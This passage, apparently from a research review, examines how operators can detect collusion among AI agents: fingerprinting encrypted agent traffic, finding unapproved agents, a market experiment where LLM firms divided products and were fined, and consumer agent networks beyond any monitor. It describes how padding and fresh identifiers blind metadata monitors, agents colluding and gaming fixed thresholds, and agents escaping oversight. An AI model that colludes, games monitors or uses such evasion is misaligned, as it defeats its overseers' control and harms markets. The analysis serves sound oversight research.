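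A classifier needs to turn this series into a fixed set of numbers, called features. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, calculated 176 features for each exchange between a user and a model. Some summarize properties of individual packets, such as their average size or the typical gap between them. Others describe totals, rates, idle periods or the order of packets.

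The most informative features describe bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Suppose an agent sends two packets of 600 bytes, receives three of 90, 110 and 95 bytes, and then sends one of 700 bytes. The exchange has three bursts: 1,200 bytes out, 295 bytes in and 700 bytes out. From the bursts' sizes, durations and spacing, an observer can infer the outline of the conversation without reading its content.

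*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents *AgentPrint*, a system that divides each traffic recording into 1,800 equal time windows and counts the packets and bytes in each direction in every window. A neural network then compares the resulting 7,200 numbers with those of known agents. A web search tends to produce one rise in traffic during retrieval and another during the summary. Image generation produces a little text, a pause and then a large transfer.

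Both methods learn from labelled recordings, so they can recognise only kinds of traffic that somebody has already collected.

### Recognising a model, a prompt or a task

Pouryousef and colleagues tested three kinds of recognition. For the first two, they sent each of 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 exchanges. For the third, they had teams of two to five agents work on ten categories of task, including bargaining, bug fixing, clinical reasoning and contract analysis. The classifier had to identify the category from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model.

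| What the classifier identifies | Guessing | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six types of prompt | 17% | 76.7% | 65% to 67% |
| Which of ten categories of team task | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85% to 86% |

The figures for models and team tasks are balanced accuracies, meaning the share of correct answers in each category, averaged across categories. The abstract gives higher figures, and Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain why. The detailed figures are safer to rely on because the researchers explain how they obtained them.

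The number of team runs is inconsistent too. It is 2,838 in the abstract and introduction, but the method section describes 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. Perhaps the abstract describes a different version of the dataset, which might also explain the inconsistent accuracies.

With traffic from only one agent, the classifier identified the team's task 66.5% of the time when all agents could contact each other and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. It also relied on more than traffic size, since its accuracy was still 54% to 59% after the researchers removed every feature based on packet sizes or volumes.

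These results come from favourable conditions. The classifier could choose only among ten known kinds of task, so it would have mislabelled any other kind. Every agent ran on the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server, without the delays of an ordinary network. The observer also knew when each run began and ended, whereas on a busy network someone would first have to work out which packets belonged to the same job.

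Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams of agents with a central planner and applied to teams without one, or the reverse. A company that reorganises its agents would probably have to record new training examples.

The categories also came from several different benchmarks. Many of the most informative features describe the size of what the agents send to the model, which includes each benchmark's task text, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the benchmarks' formats as well as the kinds of work. A similar shortcut appeared in the test of prompts, where summarisation prompts were much longer than the rest. The request traffic alone identified the type of prompt 52% of the time.

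Dangol recorded messages between agents, which Pouryousef and colleagues did not. The study combined official A2A sample agents into nine kinds of workflow, with real calls to OpenAI and Google models. A classifier given only identifiers, times, sizes and directions recognised the workflow 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was 37% after three tenths of a workflow and reached the full 67% after four tenths. It did no better than guessing on combinations of agents missing from its training data. Dangol also found that ordinary traffic between the parts of large web services was at least as easy to classify, so agent traffic is not unusually revealing.

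### A known task and a collusive one

None of these recordings contained agents known to collude. A classifier might correctly label the traffic of two sales agents as bargaining, but the label would be the same whether they were negotiating honestly or fixing prices. To find out whether encrypted traffic differs between the two, researchers would need to record honest and collusive runs of the same task with the same agents. The tests for collusion that examine bids and votes have an advantage because they use outcomes that an observer of encrypted packets cannot see.

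Task recognition might still help an operator notice agents doing something other than their assigned work. If the operator asked a team of agents to review contracts, traffic that looks like bug fixing would be suspicious. Nobody has tested this on agents that had strayed from their task. At 85% accuracy, the classifier would mislabel about one in seven runs in which the agents did their assigned work, so a single mismatch would be weak evidence. Agents that colluded while doing their assigned work might not produce a mismatch.

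### Identifying agents and their users

AgentPrint identifies the agent instead of its task. Zhang and colleagues recorded browser traffic during sessions with 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that may search the web, run code or call outside services. They wrote 150 prompts for each GPT to trigger its special abilities.

AgentPrint reached an average F1 score of 0.866. If P is the share of identifications that are correct and R is the recall, then

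F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if 90% of identifications are correct and recall is 83%, the F1 score is about 0.86. When the test included agents that AgentPrint had not been trained on, its score fell only slightly, to 0.848. But the test had only 428 recordings from 166 unfamiliar agents, compared with 7,311 from known ones. On a real network, most traffic would come from sources other than the known agents, so AgentPrint would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

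The test also favoured AgentPrint by using prompts that brought out each agent's special abilities. Agents that mainly returned text were harder to tell apart. The test used traffic between a person's browser and an agent, so it provides little evidence about agents that exchange short, similar messages with each other.

Zhang and colleagues worry about what such identifications reveal about people. Someone who often uses a diagnosis agent, for example, may be a doctor or a patient. The researchers tried to infer the occupational group of 49 real users from the agents each preferred, and the right group was among their top three guesses 69% of the time. The test was incomplete because they took the preferences from a survey and added simulated identification errors instead of observing the users' traffic.

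McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether a classifier could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They asked 28 models about it in 100 wordings, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then estimated how the classifier would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about that topic. For 17 models, they projected that it could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without false alarms.

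One target conversation per 10,000 innocent ones is a much more realistic proportion than most tests of monitors use, but the sample is too small to support the projection. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.026%. At that rate, it would raise an average of 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 innocent conversations and have at most a one-in-five chance of catching the target conversation, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. An operator searching for equally rare collusion would need a very large collection of honest traffic to rule out such a false-positive rate.

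### Agents that nobody approved

An operator has to know that its agents exist before it can monitor them. Employees run agents that their company has not approved, and these may never use its gateway. Canale and Soulis compared several ways to find them by what each is designed to see, not by how well it performed in a common test.

| Method | Agents that are not packaged products | Models running on the same machine | Laptops outside the office network | Which user is responsible |
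|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy logs | partly | no | partly | partly |
| Analysis of encrypted traffic | partly | no | no | no |
| Inventory of installed software | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Canale and Soulis' endpoint detector | partly | partly | yes | yes |

Traffic analysis might recognise an agent that has no product name, but someone has to capture the packets and train a classifier for each kind of agent. The classifier gives a probability for each connection and does not identify the program or the person. Canale and Soulis also object that inferring the topics of conversations comes too close to reading them, which is unnecessary for listing unapproved software.

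Their own detector identifies the service at the other end of a program's connection by comparing the address with ranges that a model provider has reserved, or with the computer's temporary record of recent name lookups. It then checks whether the same program also runs commands.

On the test bench with the behavioural twins, the detector flagged no harmless workloads. The two behavioural rules found only 9 and 10 of the 12 agents. Each rule also flagged the twins and an ordinary software package installation, which downloads data and runs commands much as an agent does.

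These results overstate the detector's performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected it after seeing earlier results on some of the same cases, and they ran the scans seconds after each agent started, when the record of name lookups was fresh. In a separate test, agents kept their connections open for six minutes, but the detector could not link any of those connections to a model provider after the first five minutes. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss such an agent unless its provider had reserved its own addresses. The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the detector's catalogue, though the behavioural rules flagged that agent.

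An operator would benefit from keeping both network logs and records from detectors installed on machines. Network logs may reveal agents on machines without a detector, and a detector can identify the program and user behind a suspicious connection. Both can show that an agent exists and which service it uses, which is a starting point for examining its contacts with other agents.

### Padding and its effect on monitoring

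The researchers who fingerprint this traffic mostly present their work as a warning about users' privacy, since an internet provider or a government could use the same methods to learn what people ask their agents. Dangol also identifies a commercial risk. In a live test, an attacker who saw only metadata recognised workflows from their opening steps and completed a competing action first in nearly every contested round.

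Several defences make traffic less distinctive. Padding adds filler so that messages of different lengths look alike, and batching holds back small pieces of text and sends them together. Dummy packets disguise how much the agents are sending. An agent can also use a new identifier for each interaction instead of a permanent name. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, batching and added packets, and found that each made topics harder to recognise but none gave complete protection.

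Dangol tested fixed message sizes combined with batched sending, fresh identifiers alone, and all three together. Pouryousef and colleagues changed the text itself, either by adding instructions around the prompts or by changing the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary.

| Defence | What the classifier identifies | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
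| Fresh identifiers | Which of nine workflows | 67% | about 67% | 11% |
| Fixed sizes and batching | Which of nine workflows | 67% | about 47% | 11% |
| Both together | Which of nine workflows | 67% | about 6% | 11% |
| Added instructions | Which of ten models | 93% | 70% | 10% |
| Changed temperature | Which of ten models | 93% | 75% to 89% | 10% |

Dangol reports that training a classifier on the protected traffic did not undo the combined defence. Changing the text may give less lasting protection. The classifier tested against those changes had learned from traffic with the original prompts and settings, so an observer who collected new examples might recover some of the lost accuracy.

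Strong protection adds traffic and delay. Padding every message to 1,500 bytes makes a 200-byte message seven and a half times as large. Batching delays replies, and dummy packets use bandwidth even when the agents have nothing to send.

These defences would also weaken an operator's monitor if it relied on metadata. Dangol shows that with fresh identifiers, fixed sizes and timing, and a constant stream of filler, every workflow looks the same to an observer on the network. The relative entropy between honest and collusive traffic is then zero, so by Cachin's bound a monitor that sees only what this observer sees could only guess whether agents are colluding.

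Partial defences may affect collusion monitoring more than the table suggests. Fresh identifiers alone did not make workflows harder to recognise, probably because all the agents in Dangol's recordings worked behind one orchestrator, so their identities carried little information. But a collusion monitor needs stable identifiers to combine evidence across a pair's messages, or to notice that a new pair has started exchanging messages. An operator that issues the identifiers can keep a private list of which agent each one belongs to.

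Padding has less effect on a gateway that decrypts traffic, because the gateway can discard the padding and read the real messages. A monitor on the agent's own machine can do the same. An operator can pad traffic on outside networks and still inspect it internally, if it has the legal authority and accepts the risk of having a point that can read everything. An operator that chose metadata monitoring to avoid that risk can't use this approach at the gateway.

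## Who can inspect the traffic, and published designs for doing it

Who may read agents' messages depends largely on whose agents they are. A company that runs every agent on its own network can usually read everything. When agents belong to several companies, each company can read only its own side. Consumers' agents have no common operator, so monitoring them depends on the businesses that supply their models, payments and messaging.

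### One company's agents on its own network

The company chooses the gateway, issues the agents' logins and owns or rents the machines, so it controls every chokepoint except the interface of an outside model provider. It also has the simplest legal position, because laws against interception mainly stop outsiders from reading other people's communications, and the company is at both ends of each message. Data protection law may still limit which messages it collects and how long it keeps them, because they can contain details about employees and customers.

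Most of the ways agents can get around the gateway are shared systems that nobody thinks of as communication channels, such as folders and package servers. The company can restrict or monitor these too, if it knows about them.

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary advice for developers who train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels, using infrastructure only once where possible, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. It also recommends looking for unauthorised channels on internal systems, which OpenAI's new limits on outbound traffic do not cover.

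The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. They treat obeying a prompt injection as instructed action, so a company that adopts this definition will need a separate category for injections that spread between agents.

AWS is more specific about what to measure, and recommends tracking how often each workflow runs as well as message rates, response times, errors and contacts. If the packaging comparison normally runs 20 times a day, the monitor should flag 400 runs in one night. It should also flag a jump in messages between the planner and the research agent, or a first direct message from the research agent to the writing agent. AWS also suggests comparing the map of actual contacts with the boundaries the company planned. This could expose a forbidden contact even if it began before the company recorded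 its baseline.

The guidance adds several other signals:

- falling scores for the quality of an agent's work, such as its choice of tools
- calls to cloud services that an agent has never used before
- instructions that reach an agent from an unexpected source
- loops in which agents keep triggering each other

Unusual calls of this kind finally exposed OpenAI's agents on 19 July. But none of these measurements would flag two sales agents that divide up customers by messaging at their normal rate through a permitted channel. The message counts would also miss notes on a package server unless the company had listed that server as a channel.

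AWS gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of this, so its guidance describes what to build but doesn't show that it works. The number of false alarms would depend heavily on the number of measurements. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and taking two measurements per pair every hour produces 9,120 readings a day. If one normal reading in a thousand falls outside the expected range, staff will get about nine false alarms a day. If one in a hundred does, they will get about 91.

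### Agents that belong to several companies

Suppose the purchasing company's planner asks the agents of three suppliers for quotes. The company is a party to each exchange, so it can normally log what its planner sends and receives, subject to its contracts and data protection law. But it has no right to see the messages the suppliers' agents send each other, in which the suppliers might agree on prices.

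Finding such an agreement would require records from at least one of the suppliers. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) note that legal and privacy constraints limit central logging across organisations, and that there is no authority all the organisations trust. Suppliers would also be reluctant to hand over messages that contain their costs and negotiating limits.

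A shared log could help a cartel, because rival suppliers who could read each other's bids could check that everyone was keeping to a pact. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements. The European Commission had them stop publishing these intentions. The log's reader should therefore be someone who does not compete in the market.

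A marketplace operator may be able to fill that role. Companies accept its terms to trade, and their agents must send it their bids. The agents could discuss prices elsewhere, but the resulting bids would still pass through the marketplace.

### An experiment with a market that fines its agents

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a monitor in this position. Two agents each ran a firm, and both firms made the same two products. In every round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept their own notes. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

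The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product were. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms split sales equally and 0.82 if they split them 90 to 10. They compared both measures with the levels expected if each firm independently chose its best response to the other's output. They classed collusion as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than two and a half times the expected level.

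They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion and a warning that someone might monitor their communications and production decisions.

The third used a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and could earn back good standing. One program, the Oracle, compared output and market shares with fixed thresholds. Another, the Controller, applied the listed penalty and recorded it in a log that allowed additions but no changes. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits. Each round, every agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

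| Share of runs | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Average collusion fell in all six pairings under the governance graph. The written ban was unreliable, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from monitoring. The ban and its warning together prevented severe collusion in at most five of 90 runs, a difference that could easily be chance, so telling agents that someone might be watching seems to have achieved little. But the researchers never ran the Oracle without penalties, or sent notices without fines, so they could not separate the effects of detection, punishment and advice. They also did not test the system without its log. The log is useful to a later auditor, but the program that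 imposed the penalties also wrote it, so an auditor who distrusted the marketplace operator would want a second record.

The researchers' own condition for deterrence suggests that monitoring and penalties work only in combination:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $300 and the penalty costs $1,000, the monitor has to catch at least 30% of cases to deter collusion. If either p or S is zero, the threat has no effect. By this reasoning, monitoring was necessary for the reduction, but no separate share of the reduction can be attributed to monitoring alone.

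The result is also somewhat circular. The Oracle policed specialisation and concentration, the notices advised firms to diversify, and the researchers then used the same two measures to assess collusion. Agents may have learned to stay below the thresholds without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

The researchers also give no false-positive rate. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Without a set of firms known to be competing honestly, nobody can tell how many of these actions were mistakes. Even so, the experiment supports watching outcomes at a marketplace, because there were no messages for a monitor to read.

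### Consumers' agents with no common operator

No marketplace operator is in charge of all the personal assistants that belong to millions of different people. The 2026 essay *Infrastructure exists for secret collusion in large private agent networks* considers what could develop among such agents. It defines a private agent network as a loose population of agents that communicate through channels no single monitor sees, remember things between sessions, copy useful behaviour from each other, and act through tools and payments.

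The author claims that each component of such a network exists, but not that the network itself does. One component is AgentDM, a messaging service for agents that by design does not monitor the contents of messages. Another is a system that lets agents earn money to pay for their own computing. The author examined one such agent's wallet and found that it had received 45 payments totaling less than five cents, while the agent's computing had cost about $156. Nobody has shown that the components work together, which the author concedes is a limitation of the whole argument.

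Previous proposals for safe agent economies assume a designer who can impose identities, reputations and emergency stops. The author argues that because no such designer exists here, society has to add controls at whatever chokepoints remain, and lists model providers, cloud hosts, payment services, identity checks, package registries and communication services. Each company can generally inspect what its own service handles, within its terms and the law, but has no right to inspect the rest. A payment service, for instance, learns who paid whom but may not learn why. Agents can also change services, and if an owner runs an open model at home, there is no model provider to inspect the traffic.

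The incidents of 2026 partly support the author's claim. A volunteer moderator deleted agents' posts from the German wiki, and Hugging Face locked agents out of its systems. Neither had authority over OpenAI's agents, but both controlled a place the agents used. However, OpenAI could eventually stop those agents themselves, whereas consumers' agents could continue elsewhere if one service blocked them.

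The claim is too strong if it means chokepoints are the only option. The developers of a popular assistant can ship it with safe defaults, and OpenClaw's sandbox stopped a worm completely in tests. Marketplaces can set conditions for the agents that trade on them. Neither approach would reach agents that use modified software and avoid regulated marketplaces. For those agents, the author is probably right that infrastructure companies are the main remaining observers.

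The essay places little reliance on reading messages at these chokepoints, because private channels escape content monitors and a monitoring model may share the blind spots of the agents it watches. It favours records that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as payment flows, cloud logs and the origins of software packages. This fits the evidence from the two-firm market, where agents divided up products without exchanging messages. But a payment service would have records of only a fraction of each agent's activity, and no description of the agent's job to compare them with.

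The author also admits that the argument is easier to confirm than to refute, because one documented private relay would support it, while an unsuccessful search would prove little. This is a reason to look for such networks, but not to assume they are already colluding.

### Lessons from cartel enforcement

Competition authorities also have to find a few colluders among many honest firms. They often begin with statistical screens, according to Idowu and colleagues. Electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and for companies that withhold capacity at the same time. Procurement authorities check how bids are distributed and whether firms take turns winning. When a screen flags a group, auditors examine the group's records in detail.

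Idowu and colleagues propose the same sequence for agents. A platform would log messages, actions, and what agents read from and write to memory. After an alarm, auditors could reconstruct the episode and replay it with communication altered or removed, to see whether the coordination persists. A weak alarm would lead only to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to limits on communication, and a very strong one to penalties. This suits monitors that raise many false alarms, because most mistakes would lead to an audit rather than a penalty for an innocent agent.

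They also recommend random audits, so that agents cannot predict which jobs will be checked and behave well only on those. If a platform audits 5% of jobs at random, a pair of agents that colludes in 50 jobs has about a 92% chance of having at least one of those jobs audited. The auditors would still have to recognise the collusion.

Authorities also reward insiders who come forward. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion. On an agent platform, the first agent to report a pact and supply its logs could escape the penalty, or an independent observer agent could earn a reward for each verified report.

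This may transfer less well. Agents might file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. An agent that has drifted into a collusive habit through training may not represent it as collusion, so it would have nothing to confess. Agents sometimes warn each other about people who try to manipulate them, as one did in *Agents of Chaos*, but reporting a profitable partner is harder.

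Idowu and colleagues name three further problems that affect most of their proposals:

- **Attribution.** An audit may establish that a group's behaviour was collusive without showing which agent, component or training decision caused it. Responsibility could lie with the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent or the platform that connected it to others.
- **Copied identities.** A penalty means little if the owner can launch a slightly modified copy with a clean record. Investigators have no agreed rule for when a changed agent becomes a new one.
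- **Cooperation or collusion.** Similar training and legitimate teamwork can both look like collusion. Investigators need to know what honest behaviour looks like in each market, and in new markets nobody does.

Some of the remedies also conflict. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' pseudonyms regularly so that the agents cannot form stable partnerships, but this would also hinder any monitor that relies on stable identifiers. The paper is conceptual and does not test the full set of measures.

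### Privacy, trade secrets and concentrated power

Agents' messages can reveal more than records of the websites a person visits. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone looking for a flight. A browsing record might show visits to several airlines' websites. Instructions to an agent might also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, has a limited budget, and is going to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer.

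Companies have a similar concern about trade secrets, since an agent that negotiates for them may need to know their lowest acceptable price. Whoever reads all the agents' messages at a shared gateway gains commercial knowledge and can block competitors. Traffic to most public tool servers already passes through a few companies, so requiring inspection there would increase their power.

An operator could log only metadata. This exposes less than logging message contents, but metadata can still reveal what agents are working on, and it is often not enough to tell whether they are colluding. The operator could instead screen metadata first and open the contents only after an alarm, but someone would still have to store the contents, keep them secure and decide when an alarm justifies reading them.

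Another reply is that each company would inspect messages locally, running the monitor on its own machines and sharing only the alarms, so its trade secrets would stay inside. Commercial products are starting to put controls on companies' own machines. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) covers Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines controls in the software that runs the agent with optional hardware monitoring. Separate hardware might be harder for a compromised agent to tamper with.

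Local inspection works best when the company wants to find the problem, such as an injection or an agent that disobeys the company. It is much weaker against a cartel that benefits the company, which then has no reason to report what the monitor detects. An outside auditor would have to check the monitor and its records, which brings back part of the privacy problem.

Researchers are still looking for a better compromise. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* invites proposals for detecting collusion from partial records when agents have different owners, ideally with privacy-preserving tools. It also calls for tools that trace a failure to particular agents or chains of delegation.

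A third reply is to have every agent sign its messages, so that an investigator can connect one agent's actions over time. Tying the signing key to an accountable owner would also make it harder to escape a penalty by starting a fresh copy of the agent. A signature would show who sent a bid, but not whether the bidder had agreed to lose.

Flanagan worries most that such identifiers could let different services link one person's activities. She points out that a service may need proof that an agent is authorized to take an action without needing to know who authorized it. Using a separate identifier for each service would make linking harder, but it would also prevent monitors from combining evidence across services, which may be the only way to detect collusion among agents that use several of them. The choice between preventing linking and detecting collusion is partly political, and better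 cryptography could reduce the conflict but probably not remove it.

### Standards for agent identity and logs

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft paper from the same month, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. One candidate is OAuth, which gives a program limited permission to act for a user and which MCP already uses. Another is SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs.

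Most of the paper's questions about monitoring are still open. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to connect its actions to a person's authorisation, and how to make its logs tamper-proof and verifiable. They also want to track where an agent's inputs came from, which would help limit prompt injections.

The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise, where a company has the most control. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so it would do little at first for markets with several companies or for consumers' agents. NIST received more than 600 responses. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference talk, still described the demonstration as planned.

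In a post based on those responses, NIST observes that many of these difficulties have troubled identity management for decades. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment". PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as acknowledging that US agencies have no unified system for establishing agents' identities.

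Rules on logging are more developed for single systems than for groups of agents. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. But a complete log of one company's system may still omit what another company's agents agreed among themselves.

Flanagan reports that the recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, included a session on tracing agents' interactions and delegated authority. Participants also discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. The distinction matters when an agent creates a subagent for part of a job, because it is not settled what a service needs to know about the subagent. If a log records only the software's identity, an investigator cannot tell which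 of a thousand identical copies made a suspicious bid.
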